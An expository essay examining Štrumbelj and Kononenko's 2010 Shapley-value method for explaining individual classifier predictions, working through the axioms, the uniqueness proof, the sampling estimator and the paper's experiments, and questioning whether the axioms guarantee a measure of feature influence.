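# The axioms of Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) for explaining predictions with Shapley contributions, and their standing as a standard for explanation methods

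## Dividing a prediction among features: the Shapley value and its four axioms

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied the rule to machine learning. In their version, the players are the facts about one case, such as a passenger's sex or ticket class, and the gain is the prediction a trained model makes from them. They argued that because of the axioms behind the rule, the resulting numbers faithfully describe how each fact affected the prediction.

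Later writers disagree. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue that ranking features by Shapley value can place features that are provably irrelevant to a prediction above provably relevant ones. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) keep the Shapley value but point out that analysts set up the game in many ways and get very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless".

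### From a classifier to a list of numbers

A classifier is a function that takes a list of feature values, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns a score for each possible label. In the 2010 paper, every score lies between 0 and 1. The scores can be probabilities that add up to 1, or just 1 for the label the classifier picks and 0 for the rest. To explain a prediction, the analyst first chooses a label, usually the predicted one, and then considers only that label's score.

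Explaining one prediction is narrower than explaining a model. A feature can matter across a whole dataset but have almost no effect on a single prediction, or the reverse. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods for explaining single predictions, says users want to know which features mattered and by how much. The answer is a list of n numbers, one for each feature value. Each number is called a contribution, and it is the share of the difference between this prediction and the average prediction that a method assigns to that feature value. A contribution can be positive or negative, since a feature value can raise or lower the score.

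The 2010 paper opens with the example of a passenger on the Titanic. A classifier put her chance of survival at 67%, against a prior of 32%. Being female was the only feature in her favour, and it outweighed the rest. Travelling third class counted against her, and being an adult did so slightly. The classifier was Naive Bayes, a simple type whose formula becomes a sum with one term per feature when you take logarithms, so those terms give the contributions directly. Most classifiers can't be broken down this way, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko wanted a method that works for any of them.

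Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, contrast feature attribution, which scores every feature, with feature selection, which picks out a subset of features sufficient for the prediction. A score carries more information than membership in a subset, so it needs more justification. The axioms are an attempt to justify giving a feature a score of, say, 0.2 rather than 0.3.

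### Coalitions and what a player adds

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the value in 1953 to solve a problem in game theory. Cambridge University Press later reissued his paper as *A value for n-person games* (2009). Game theorists assumed that players can put a value on every prospect a game might lead to, including having to play another game. They therefore needed a way to determine what playing a game is worth to a player.

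A game of this kind has a set of players, N = {1, …, n}, and a characteristic function v. Any subset S of N is a coalition, and v gives each coalition a number, its worth, with v(∅) = 0 for the empty coalition. Shapley's *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) gives the example of a landlord who owns a cornfield and peasants who own no land. A coalition without the landlord is worth 0, and a coalition of the landlord and k peasants is worth f(k), the money value of the crop that k labourers can raise. When the players are features, a coalition is a set of features whose values the analyst treats as known while ignoring the others.

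The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S is the value that i adds by joining, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). It depends on which players are already in S. For example, a peasant adds nothing if he joins before the landlord, but adds the corn that his labour produces if he joins after.

In a two-player game with v({1}) = 10, v({2}) = 20 and v({1,2}) = 50, the players make 20 more together than they would apart, and this surplus has to be divided. If player 1 joins first, she adds 10 and player 2 then adds 40. If player 2 joins first, he adds 20 and player 1 then adds 30. The Shapley value is each player's average contribution over the two orders, which is (10 + 30)/2 = 20 for player 1 and (40 + 20)/2 = 30 for player 2.

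With n players there are n! orders, and the rule is the same. Write Preᵢ(O) for the set of players who come before i in the order O. Then

φᵢ(v) = (1/n!) · Σ [ v(Preᵢ(O) ∪ {i}) − v(Preᵢ(O)) ], summed over all orders O.

Shapley described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". This form makes the landlord's value in the cornfield example easy to calculate. With n players, he is equally likely to join in any of the n positions, and in position k he adds f(k − 1), so his value is the average of f(0), f(1), …, f(n − 1).

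The second form runs over coalitions instead of orders:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all coalitions S that do not contain i.

Here |S| is the number of players in S. Sarpong and Commey give a counting argument that shows the two forms agree. The members of S can arrive in |S|! orders, followed by i, and the remaining players can then arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. So the weight on each marginal contribution is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S precede i.

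The lecture notes *The Shapley value*, on the website of Université Paris-Dauphine, include an example with three players. Each player alone is worth 0. Players 1 and 2 together are worth 90, players 1 and 3 are worth 80, players 2 and 3 are worth 70, and all three are worth 120. Player 1 adds 0 to the empty coalition (weight 1/3), 90 to player 2 (weight 1/6), 80 to player 3 (weight 1/6) and 50 to the other two together (weight 1/3). The weighted sum is 45, which is player 1's Shapley value. The same calculation gives 40 for player 2 and 35 for player 3, and the three values add up to 120.

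### The four axioms

Averaging over orders looks reasonable, but so do plenty of other rules. The case for this one rests on four conditions on φ, the rule that turns a characteristic function into a list of shares. In the form Štrumbelj and Kononenko use, they are:

- Efficiency. The shares add up to the worth of the full coalition: φ₁(v) + … + φₙ(v) = v(N).
- Symmetry. Two players who make the same difference everywhere get the same share: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
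- Dummy. A player who never makes any difference gets nothing: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S that does not contain i, then φᵢ(v) = 0. Such a player is a null player.
- Additivity. Take two games v and w with the same players, and let u be the game in which each coalition is worth the sum of its worths in v and w. Then the shares add up too: φᵢ(u) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w) for every player i.

Texts group these axioms differently. Shapley had three, as Sobolev records in the encyclopedia entry *Shapley value*, because his first axiom implies both efficiency and dummy. It applies to any carrier, meaning a coalition T such that v(S) = v(S ∩ T) for every S, and it requires the members of T to share exactly v(T). The set of all players is always a carrier, which gives efficiency. If i is a null player, the set of all players except i is also a carrier, so the other players share the whole total and i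 gets zero.

The Paris-Dauphine notes use "dummy" more broadly, for a player who adds the same amount, v({i}), to every coalition and should therefore receive v({i}). A null player is a dummy for whom that amount is zero. Given efficiency and additivity, the two versions of the axiom are equivalent.

### Why only one rule passes

Shapley's theorem states that the average given above is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms for every game.

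The simplest games are the unanimity games. For a nonempty coalition T, the unanimity game u_T is worth 1 to every coalition that includes all of T and 0 to every other coalition. If this game is multiplied by a number c, players outside T still add nothing to any coalition, so they are null players and the dummy axiom gives them 0. Players inside T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares. By efficiency the shares add up to c, so each member of T must get c/|T|.

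There are 2ⁿ − 1 unanimity games for n players, and every characteristic function is a sum of multiples of them in exactly one way. Additivity then determines each player's share in the whole game, which must be the sum of her shares in the pieces. The two-player game above breaks up into 10 for player 1 alone, 20 for player 2 alone, and 20 that exists only when both are present. Splitting the last piece evenly gives 10 + 10 = 20 for player 1 and 20 + 10 = 30 for player 2, as before.

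Pieces can be negative. In the three-player game, the pairs' pieces are 90, 80 and 70, which add up to 240, but all three players together are worth only 120. The trio's piece is therefore −120, and player 1 gets 45 + 40 − 40 = 45.

So at most one rule satisfies the axioms, and the average over orders does satisfy them. It meets the efficiency axiom because the marginal contributions in any single order cover every step from the empty coalition to the full one, so they add up to v(N), and averaging over orders preserves that total. The other three axioms follow directly from the formula.

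None of the four axioms is redundant, because each of the first four rules in this table satisfies three of them in every game and breaks the remaining one in some game. The table shows each rule's shares in the game with worths 10, 20 and 50.

| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player gets what he or she is worth alone | 10 | 20 | Efficiency |
| Each player gets the marginal contribution in one fixed order, 1 before 2 | 10 | 40 | Symmetry |
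| All players get equal shares | 25 | 25 | Dummy |
| All players except null players get equal shares | 25 | 25 | Additivity |
| Shapley value | 20 | 30 | None |

The fourth rule is not obviously unfair. It distributes the whole total, treats equivalent players equally and gives null players nothing. Its only fault is that it returns 20 and 30 when applied to the three pieces separately, but 25 and 25 when applied to the whole.

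*The Shapley value* calls symmetry and dummy clearly desirable but additivity "harder to motivate in some cases". According to the notes, additivity is natural where v is an expected payoff, since one wants to add up values across different states of the world, and where players share the cost of several services. In other settings, players may behave in the combined game in ways unrelated to their behaviour in either part, and it is then unclear why their shares should add. The game theorist H. Peyton Young avoided the axiom by requiring instead that a player's share depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. Together with efficiency and symmetry, this requirement also singles out the Shapley value.

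The theorem also concerns a rule for a whole family of games, and imposing the axioms on a single game is not enough to determine the split. In the two-player example, neither player is a null player and the two are not interchangeable, so efficiency, symmetry and dummy allow any split that adds up to 50. Getting 20 and 30 requires additivity, which relates the game to other games. The family need not be large. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that for any given game it is enough to impose the axioms on the games one can build by adding and subtracting its own subgames (the same game with only some of its players taking part).

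### Where the model comes in

The four axioms describe a game v and its players, not a classifier, its features or its predictions. Two players are "interchangeable" if they make the same difference to v, and a player is "null" if it makes no difference. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) sums up the dummy axiom as "irrelevant players receive nothing", which is accurate as long as "irrelevant" means only that v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S without i.

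Shapley acknowledged that his value depends on how well v represents the game. The introduction to *A value for n-person games* lists the adequacy of characteristic functions among the assumptions he took from earlier theory. In 1967 he warned that this assumption sometimes fails. For instance, if v(S) is what a coalition can secure whatever the others do, it is too pessimistic when the others would also hurt themselves by carrying out their worst threats against the coalition.

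A classifier normally needs a value for every feature, so defining a characteristic function for it means deciding what its score is when only some of the values are known. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), a mathematics thesis by van Batenburg, gives one way to do this. It divides a black-and-white photograph of 256 by 256 pixels into four blocks, which are the players. A coalition's value is the model's score for the photograph with every block outside the coalition blacked out, minus its score for an all-black picture, so the empty coalition is worth 0.

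Four blocks make 16 coalitions, hence 16 pictures, and the Shapley values depend only on the model's scores for those pictures. A second model with the same scores for all 16 but different scores for every other photograph would get the same contributions. Van Batenburg mentions averaging over the training data as an alternative to blacking out blocks. This will usually give a different v, and the theorem holds for that v too.

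Štrumbelj and Kononenko interpret the dummy axiom to mean that a feature with no influence on the classifier's prediction gets a contribution of 0. This follows from the axiom only if such a feature is also a null player in the game the analyst has built, which Shapley's theorem does not guarantee.

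## The 2010 argument that the axioms guarantee a measure of influence

Štrumbelj and Kononenko started from a fault in earlier explanation methods, built a method without it, and then proved that the numbers their method produces are Shapley values. They introduce the axioms only later, when they ask why anyone should prefer this way of dividing up a prediction to the other possible ways.

### Ignoring one feature at a time

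They knew of two other methods that could explain a single prediction of any classifier. Kononenko had published one of them in 2008 with Marko Robnik-Šikonja. The other came from Lemaire, Feraud and Voisine (2008), in *Contact personalization using a score understanding method*. Both methods ignore one feature at a time. The analyst holds the other features at their actual values, lets feature i run through its possible values, averages the resulting scores, and subtracts that average from the original score:

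contribution of i = f(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ) − average of f(x₁, …, Xᵢ, …, xₙ) over the values of Xᵢ.

This works well when the model just adds up one term per feature. *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2013) gives the example f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, where each feature is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. For the input (1/2, 1/3), the formula gives the first feature a contribution of 1 and the second −1. It's hard to see what else the answer could be, since neither term depends on the other feature.

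Covering one value at a time goes wrong when features overlap. Suppose you ask someone who knows Boolean logic for the result of (1 OR 1), and the answer is 1. You then cover the first value and ask for the result of "something OR 1". The answer is still 1. Knowing the first value made no difference, so on this approach it is irrelevant, and by the same reasoning so is the second. Štrumbelj and Kononenko call this "of course, an incorrect explanation". They don't argue for this, but an argument is easy to supply. The result could have been 0, and only the two values could explain why it wasn't.

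The formula can also produce contributions whose total is too large. Robnik-Šikonja (2018), in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, applies it to a perfect model of the parity of three binary features (whether an odd number of them equal 1), with a fourth feature that plays no part. The model gives the correct label a score of 1. Removing any one of the three values lowers the score to 1/2, so each of the three features gets a contribution of 1/2 and the fourth gets 0. These contributions identify the right features, but they add up to 3/2, while the prediction is only 1/2 above the average.

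Robnik-Šikonja concedes in the same article that the 2008 method misses disjunctions and redundant features. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), which came from outside the group, similarly objects that an earlier method by Lemaire and Féraud cannot measure interactions because it takes each input in turn.

### A worth for every coalition

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2008), in *Towards a Model Independent Method for Explaining Classification for Individual Instances*, had already tested the one-at-a-time method extensively and proposed a replacement based on interactions between features. For that, the analyst has to ignore every possible set of features, not only single ones. The 2010 version does this with a quantity that Štrumbelj and Kononenko call the prediction difference. For a coalition S, it is

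Δ(S) = average of f(x on S, y elsewhere) − average of f(y).

The first average holds the features in S at their actual values and varies the others through every combination of values they could take. The second varies all the features this way. With ten yes-or-no features, a coalition S of seven leaves three to vary, so the first average covers 8 scores and the second covers 1,024.

For the empty coalition, the two averages are the same, so Δ(∅) = 0 and Δ is a proper characteristic function. For the full coalition, Δ(N) is the model's score for this case minus its average score, which is the total to divide. This is an expected-value game, meaning that a coalition's worth is the model's average output with that coalition's values held fixed, minus the overall average.

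Every combination of values counts equally in these averages, however rare it is in the data. Štrumbelj and Kononenko defend this by saying that they make "no assumption about the prior relevance of individual feature values" and are equally interested in each value's contribution. Few of the Titanic's passengers were children, but a uniform average gives "child" as much weight as "adult", so the average prediction may be far from the passengers' actual survival rate of 32%.

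Readers have disagreed about which distribution the averages follow. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the explanation method SHAP in 2017, took it to be that of the training data, while Merrick and Taly in 2019 took it to be uniform. The uniform reading is right, because the 2010 paper states the assumption outright and its formula agrees. The sampling algorithm may have caused the confusion. It calls for "a random instance" from the whole space of possible inputs, but the phrase could suggest a row of the dataset.

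A year earlier, Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja (2009) had defined Δ differently in *Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values*. They retrained the classifier on only the features in S, classified the case again, and subtracted the prediction of a classifier trained on no features. This avoids running through all the combinations of missing values, but it requires a new classifier for every coalition, and the analyst needs the training data and the learning algorithm as well as the finished model. Štrumbelj and Kononenko dropped this approach in 2010, partly because they wanted a method that needs only a classifier's inputs and outputs.

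Retraining also changes what the influences measure. Ferrettini, Aligon and Soulé-Dupuy (2020), in *Explaining single predictions*, retrained decision trees on the Iris data, which give the petal and sepal measurements of three kinds of iris. Their tree recognises one kind, Setosa, by petal width alone. But when they left out one measurement at a time and retrained, all four measurements got an influence of 0 for Setosa because, as in the (1 OR 1) problem, a tree without petal width can use petal length and do just as well.

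They also tried scoring each measurement by how well a classifier does with that measurement alone. Petal length and petal width then tied at 0.316, although the original tree doesn't use petal length to recognise Setosa. With the tree held fixed, as in the 2010 definition, petal length is a null player for that label and gets 0. The 2010 definition is therefore better for explaining one particular classifier.

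### Interactions and equal shares

There are 2ⁿ coalitions, and the user wants only n numbers. To get there, Štrumbelj and Kononenko suppose that every set of feature values W may contribute something of its own, beyond what its smaller subsets contribute. They call this amount the interaction I(W). The prediction difference for S is then the sum of all the interactions inside S:

Δ(S) = Σ I(W), summed over all W ⊆ S.

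With I(∅) = 0, you can compute the interactions starting from the smallest sets. For a single feature, I({1}) = Δ({1}). For a pair, I({1,2}) = Δ({1,2}) − Δ({1}) − Δ({2}). For a larger set S, you subtract the interactions of all its smaller subsets from Δ(S). For any classifier, this gives exactly one value for each interaction. I(W) is the coefficient of the unanimity game for coalition W in the proof of Shapley's theorem.

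The method then gives each feature value an equal share of every interaction it takes part in:

φᵢ = Σ I(W) / |W|, summed over all W that contain i.

They argue that the members of W are equally responsible for the interaction, "as the interaction would otherwise not exist". If you take away any one of them, it disappears. This is a decent reason for equal shares, but not a conclusive one. In every interaction that includes feature 1, a rule could give feature 1 twice as much as each other member. That rule would still distribute the whole total, give null players nothing and satisfy additivity, and would break only symmetry. So equal sharing already assumes something very close to the symmetry axiom, before the axioms enter the argument.

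Theorem 2 in the paper states that these contributions are the Shapley values of the game Δ. The proof first writes each interaction directly in terms of Δ:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|W|) Δ(W), summed over all W ⊆ S.

Next, it substitutes this into the formula for φᵢ and adds up the weights on each Δ(S ∪ {i}). Let s be the number of features in S, and let k = n − s − 1 be the number outside S ∪ {i}. The term Δ(S ∪ {i}) turns up in the interaction of every set that contains S ∪ {i}. There are C(k, a) such sets with a extra features (C(k, a) is the number of ways to choose a things from k). Each brings in the term with sign (−1)^a, divided by the size of the set, s + 1 + a. The total weight is

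1/(s+1) − C(k,1)/(s+2) + C(k,2)/(s+3) − … ± 1/n = ∫₀¹ xˢ(1 − x)ᵏ dx = s!(n − s − 1)!/n!.

The first equality follows from expanding (1 − x)ᵏ and integrating term by term. The second is a standard result about the beta function. The term Δ(S) gets the same weight with a minus sign, so φᵢ is the weighted sum of the marginal contributions Δ(S ∪ {i}) − Δ(S), which is the Shapley value in its coalition form. With three features and S empty, for example, the series is 1 − 2/2 + 1/3 = 1/3, the usual Shapley weight for joining an empty coalition.

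The theorem connects the method to Shapley's result, so these contributions satisfy all the axioms. The proof itself does not use the axioms.

### The calculation for (1 OR 1)

Štrumbelj and Kononenko then return to the example on which the older methods failed. It has two features, each 0 or 1, and the input is (1, 1).

| Known values | Inputs averaged | Average result | Δ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
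| None | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
| First | (1,0), (1,1) | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Second | (0,1), (1,1) | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Both | (1,1) | 1 | 1/4 | −1/4 |

If you know nothing, the chance that the result is 1 is 3/4. If you know either value, the result is certain, a gain of 1/4. Learning the other value as well adds nothing. The two single interactions already add up to 1/2, so the interaction of the pair has to be −1/4 to bring the total back down. Each input gets its own 1/4 and half of the −1/4:

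φ₁ = φ₂ = 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.

Both inputs now have a positive contribution, and together they account for the whole difference between the prediction and the average.

In this example, whichever input arrives first adds 1/4, and whichever arrives last adds 0. The older methods went wrong by ignoring only one feature at a time, which measures what a feature adds when it arrives last, Δ(N) − Δ(N without i), and so gives both inputs 0. Measuring what each feature adds when it arrives first, as Ferrettini and colleagues did in their second test, would give each input 1/4, and the two would sum to twice the available total. It would also give every feature 0 in the parity example, where knowing one value alone gives no information about the result. The Shapley value in that example is 1/6 for each of the three features that matter, which adds up to the correct 1/2.

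Both shortcuts can fail on the same case. Suppose a model has four binary features and computes (a XOR b) OR (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is 1, and suppose both XORs are true for the input being explained. The model's average result is 3/4, and knowing any one feature leaves it there. The result for this input is 1, and ignoring any one feature leaves it at 1. A feature adds something only at an intermediate stage, as when b is already known and a completes the pair. Averaging over all the orders includes these stages and gives each feature 1/16. Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote that producing effective contributions "requires observing the power set of all features", meaning all the subsets. Cases like this one are good evidence that the two shortcuts are not enough.

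### From the axioms to influence

After Theorem 2, Štrumbelj and Kononenko describe the first three axioms, efficiency, symmetry and dummy, as "of particular interest". They say that efficiency makes the contributions add up to Δ(N), so they are "implicitly normalized" and easier to compare across cases and models. They define every term in this comment, and the sum is correct for any classifier.

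The next two comments introduce the word "influence". On symmetry, Štrumbelj and Kononenko write that two feature values with "an identical influence on the prediction" get contributions of equal size. On the dummy axiom, they write that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0. The axioms contain only equations about the game. To get from these equations to the comments, you need to know what influence is, and the 2010 paper never defines it.

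Štrumbelj and Kononenko conclude that these properties together ensure that "any effect the features might have on the classifiers output will be ..." in the contributions, and that this solves the problems with earlier methods. But the dummy axiom only guarantees that a feature that makes no difference gets a contribution of zero, not that a feature with an effect gets a nonzero contribution. Efficiency and symmetry don't guarantee this either, since a feature's positive and negative marginal contributions could cancel out.

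The formula supports the claim better than the axioms do. It gives every marginal contribution a positive weight, so whatever a feature adds to any coalition is included in the average. The older methods did not include all of these contributions in the (1 OR 1) example.

In their conclusion, Štrumbelj and Kononenko write that the method's theoretical properties "guarantee" that the contributions "will reveal the influence of feature values", whatever concepts the classifier has learned. They infer that the method is suitable for any classifier. They go further when explaining how to read the contributions, stating that if one feature value has a larger contribution than another, "it has a larger influence on the model's prediction", and that the sign shows whether it pushes the output up or down. This reading ranks all the features by influence, whereas symmetry and dummy cover only the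 cases where influence is equal or absent.

In a later article, *Explanation and Reliability of Individual Predictions*, Kononenko, Štrumbelj and colleagues (2013) define the influence of a set of features as the expected prediction given their values minus the expected prediction when no feature values are known. This is Δ. If influence meant the same thing in 2010, the guarantee holds but is weak, because it means only that the contributions summarise the game from which the analyst computed them. "No influence" would also have to mean that a feature adds nothing to any coalition, not just that its own Δ is zero, because in the parity example each feature alone has Δ = 0 but a contribution of 1/6.

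The 2010 sampling procedure suggests a more concrete meaning. Running through every order and every combination of values takes too long when there are many features, so the program estimates each contribution from random samples. For each sample of feature i's contribution, it draws a random order of the features and a random instance y, then builds two inputs. In both, the features before i in the order take their values from the actual case, and the features after i take theirs from y. Feature i has its actual value in one input and its value from y in the other. The program records the difference between the two scores, and the contribution is the average of this difference over all possible draws.

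So a contribution is the average change in the output when a feature's actual value replaces a random one, with the other features set partly to their actual values and partly to random ones. This is a recognisable kind of influence, based on what the classifier does when an input changes. A feature that never changes the output gets 0 under this definition too. This definition is probably the best reading of the guarantee, although Štrumbelj and Kononenko introduce the procedure to save computing time, not as a definition.

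Štrumbelj and Kononenko list additivity as the fourth axiom but never explain what it means for an explanation. Yet it is the only one of the four that rules out splitting the total equally among all features except null players. In the (1 OR 1) example, that split gives each input 1/8, as the Shapley value does. Any rule that satisfies efficiency and symmetry must give the same result, because the total is 1/4 and the two inputs are interchangeable. The example therefore can't show that the Shapley value is better than other rules that satisfy those two axioms.

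Suppose the total for the Titanic passenger is the rise in her predicted chance of survival from 32% to 67%, and none of her three feature values is a null player. The equal split gives each value a third of the 35 points, so travelling third class gets a positive contribution of nearly 12 points even though it lowered her predicted chance of survival. This rule satisfies the first three axioms, so those axioms are not enough to ensure that contributions reveal influence. The case for the Shapley value in particular has to rest on additivity, or on the earlier argument for sharing each interaction equally.

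The authors' later papers do little to fill this gap. Kononenko and colleagues list three "desirable properties" of the contributions, and additivity is not one of them. In their other 2013 article, Štrumbelj and Kononenko do interpret additivity, saying that contributions are "additive across instances". Their formula requires Δ for x + y to equal the sum of the Δs for instances x and y. If x + y means adding the feature values, this fails even for most linear models. The term for feature i in Δ is βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient and E[Xᵢ] its average value, so the sum of the two Δs subtracts the average twice, while Δ for x + y subtracts it only once.

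A more charitable reading is that you add the two games rather than the two cases. A feature's contribution to the sum of two patients' risk scores is then the sum of its contributions to each score. This is true and convenient for anyone who wants totals over many patients, but it doesn't explain why a measure of influence on a single prediction must be additive.

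## What the 2010 paper's examples and experiments show

In the second half of the 2010 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko test their method on trained models. They measure how close their sampling program gets to the exact contributions and how long it takes. They also print explanations of individual predictions for readers to judge by eye, since they consider the usefulness of an explanation "a more subjective matter". The measurements are solid, but only the printed explanations help show whether contributions reveal influence.

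### Why sampling gives the right answer

With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million coalitions. Calculating all their worths exactly would mean averaging about 3.5 billion scores in total, so the program samples instead.

To estimate the contribution of ticket class for the Titanic passenger, an adult woman in third class, the program draws a random order of the features, for example sex, class, age, and a random instance, for example a boy in first class. Sex comes before class in the order, so it keeps the woman's value. Age comes after class, so it takes the boy's. The model then scores a girl in third class and a girl in first class, and the difference between the two scores is one sample.

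A single sample can be far off, but the average of many samples settles on the contribution. To see why, start from the Shapley value as an average over orders of Δ(Pre ∪ {i}) − Δ(Pre), where Pre is the set of features before i. Each Δ(S) is itself an average, over all instances y, of f(x on S, y elsewhere) − f(y). When you subtract one Δ from the other, the f(y) terms cancel, which leaves

φᵢ = average of [ f(x on Pre ∪ {i}, y elsewhere) − f(x on Pre, y elsewhere) ] over all orders and all instances y.

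This average weights every pair of an order and an instance equally, and the program is equally likely to draw any pair. Each sample is therefore an unbiased estimate of φᵢ, meaning that its expected value is exactly φᵢ. The program never has to compute Δ for any coalition.

The average of m samples has variance σᵢ²/m, where σᵢ² is the variance of a single sample, and for large m it is approximately normally distributed. To get within e of the true contribution with 99% confidence, you need

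m = 2.58² · σᵢ² / e².

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a sample lies between −1 and 1 and its variance can't exceed 1. For an error below 0.01, the formula then gives about 66,000 samples, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko round to 65,000. Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't rely on the normal approximation, would require about 106,000.

The number of features does not appear in the formula, so 65,000 samples per feature are enough whether the model has five features or 500. The total number of samples still grows with the number of features, and each sample takes two predictions. The 99% applies to each contribution separately, so in an explanation with 100 features, you can expect about one contribution to miss by more than 0.01 if the variance is as large as possible.

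### Errors and running times

Štrumbelj and Kononenko tested eight types of model: decision trees, Naive Bayes, support vector machines, neural networks, random forests, logistic regression, and boosted versions of Naive Bayes and decision trees (boosting trains a series of simple models and combines their votes). They used 23 data sets. Eight were synthetic, made for testing explanation methods, with known concepts such as parity and disjunction. One came from the Institute of Oncology in Ljubljana, and the other 14 came from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine.

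Štrumbelj and Kononenko needed the exact contributions to measure the error, so they restricted this test to artificial data sets with few features. They trained each model on half of the data, then calculated exact and sampled contributions for the other half. About a thousand samples per feature gave a reasonably small error, and with more than 10,000 every contribution was very close to its exact value. This roughly matches the formula. The highest variance for any feature value in their tests was 0.44, on a data set about the colours of a chessboard. At that variance, a thousand samples put 99% of estimates within about 0.05 of the exact value, and 10,000 put them within about 0.02.

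Models that had learned little took few samples to explain, because their output hardly changes when the inputs do. Naive Bayes, for example, was right 32% of the time on a data set where always guessing the most common class would be right 33% of the time, and its predictions took few samples to explain. A neural network that had learned a complicated rule took the most.

"Error" here means the distance between a sampled contribution and the exact Shapley value of the expected-value game. The program's estimates would converge on that value just as quickly even if it were a poor measure of influence.

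Štrumbelj and Kononenko drew 50,000 samples per feature to estimate the variances, timed the models' predictions, and calculated how long an explanation with an error below 0.01 at 99% confidence would take on an ordinary laptop. Explanations took almost no time on data sets with few features and less than a minute on most of the larger ones. The exceptions were boosted Naive Bayes on a few of the larger data sets and the neural network on one about mushrooms. The clear failure was a heart arrhythmia data set with 279 features, where explaining one prediction of boosted Naive Bayes took more than an hour. They accepted that the method is less suitable for models with several hundred features, but pointed out that an explanation with hundreds of entries would be hard to read anyway.

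Štrumbelj and Kononenko left more efficient ways of allocating samples to later work. In their follow-up article, published online in 2013 and in print in 2014, they estimated each feature's variance during sampling and took each new sample where it would reduce the expected error most. This made the estimates noticeably more accurate for the same number of samples. They also tried replacing random draws with more evenly spread ones, which helped less.

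### The explained predictions

Near the end of the 2010 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko return to the Titanic passenger, this time with sampled contributions. For Naive Bayes, these look very similar to the contributions obtained by taking logarithms of the model's formula. They then compare this explanation with one for a neural network's prediction for the same passenger. The network gave her a lower chance of survival, and according to the explanation this was because travelling third class counted much more heavily against her. The two explanations show that a general method lets you compare how different models treat the same case.

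The Naive Bayes half of this example is the closest the paper comes to an independent check, because the logarithmic terms come straight from the model and don't involve coalitions. The check is loose because these terms add up on a logarithmic scale, while the Shapley contributions add up on a scale of probabilities, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko could only compare the overall pattern. The older one-at-a-time methods also do well on this easy case, so agreement here is not a reason to prefer the Shapley value to them.

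Monks1 is an artificial data set with six features, in which the class is 1 if the first two features are equal or the fifth equals 1. The other three features don't affect the class. Naive Bayes treats features as independent within each class, so it can't learn that equality matters, and it misclassifies the example. Boosted decision trees learn the whole rule and classify it correctly. The explanations show this difference, but in both models the fifth feature's value of 2 counts against class 1. Its contribution is therefore negative for the boosted trees, even though they predict class 1.

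In the follow-up, Štrumbelj and Kononenko used a neural network that had learned the rule and a case from the same data set in which both conditions hold. Changing any single feature of this case does not change the network's prediction, so a one-at-a-time method would give all six features a contribution of 0. The fault shown by the (1 OR 1) problem therefore occurs in trained models too, and this example makes a better case for the method than any in the 2010 paper.

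The Zoo data set describes animals by features such as legs, teeth and hair. A decision tree and a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) both classified one animal as a bird. The tree did so because the animal has feathers. For the forest, the explanation lists the animal's two legs, along with its feathers and its lack of teeth and hair. If the tree tests only for feathers, every other feature is a null player and feathers must receive the whole total, so the axioms alone determine the explanation. A zoologist would probably rank feathers above two legs in the forest's explanation, since people also have two legs, but that would be a criticism of the forest, not of its explanation. We can't tell from the example whether the forest relies on legs that much.

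Two further examples involve models that have learned the wrong thing. In the Xor data set, the class is the parity of the first three features, a rule that logistic regression can't represent. The explanation gives no feature a significant contribution, because the model's outputs vary little. Every sample used to estimate a contribution is a difference between two of those outputs, so a contribution can't exceed the gap between the highest and lowest of them. In the Random data set, the features have no connection with the class, but a support vector machine (a model that separates classes with a boundary) overfitted, learning accidental patterns in its training data, and the features received substantial contributions. Štrumbelj and Kononenko count this as a success, because an explanation should show what the model has learned "regardless of whether the knowledge is correct or not".

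Štrumbelj and Kononenko are right about that, and their follow-up demonstrates it more neatly. They built a data set with five features in which the fourth and fifth are copies of the first and second. A neural network and a set of bagged decision trees (trees trained on random resamplings of the data) predicted the class equally well. The network used both features in each pair, while the trees used only one, and the contributions differed accordingly. No measure computed from the data alone could distinguish a feature from its copy.

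Apart from the loose check for Naive Bayes on the Titanic passenger, Štrumbelj and Kononenko do not compare the contributions in these examples with an independent measure of influence. On the artificial data, they knew which features determine the class, so they could tell which contributions should be zero and often which should be positive, but not how large each one should be.

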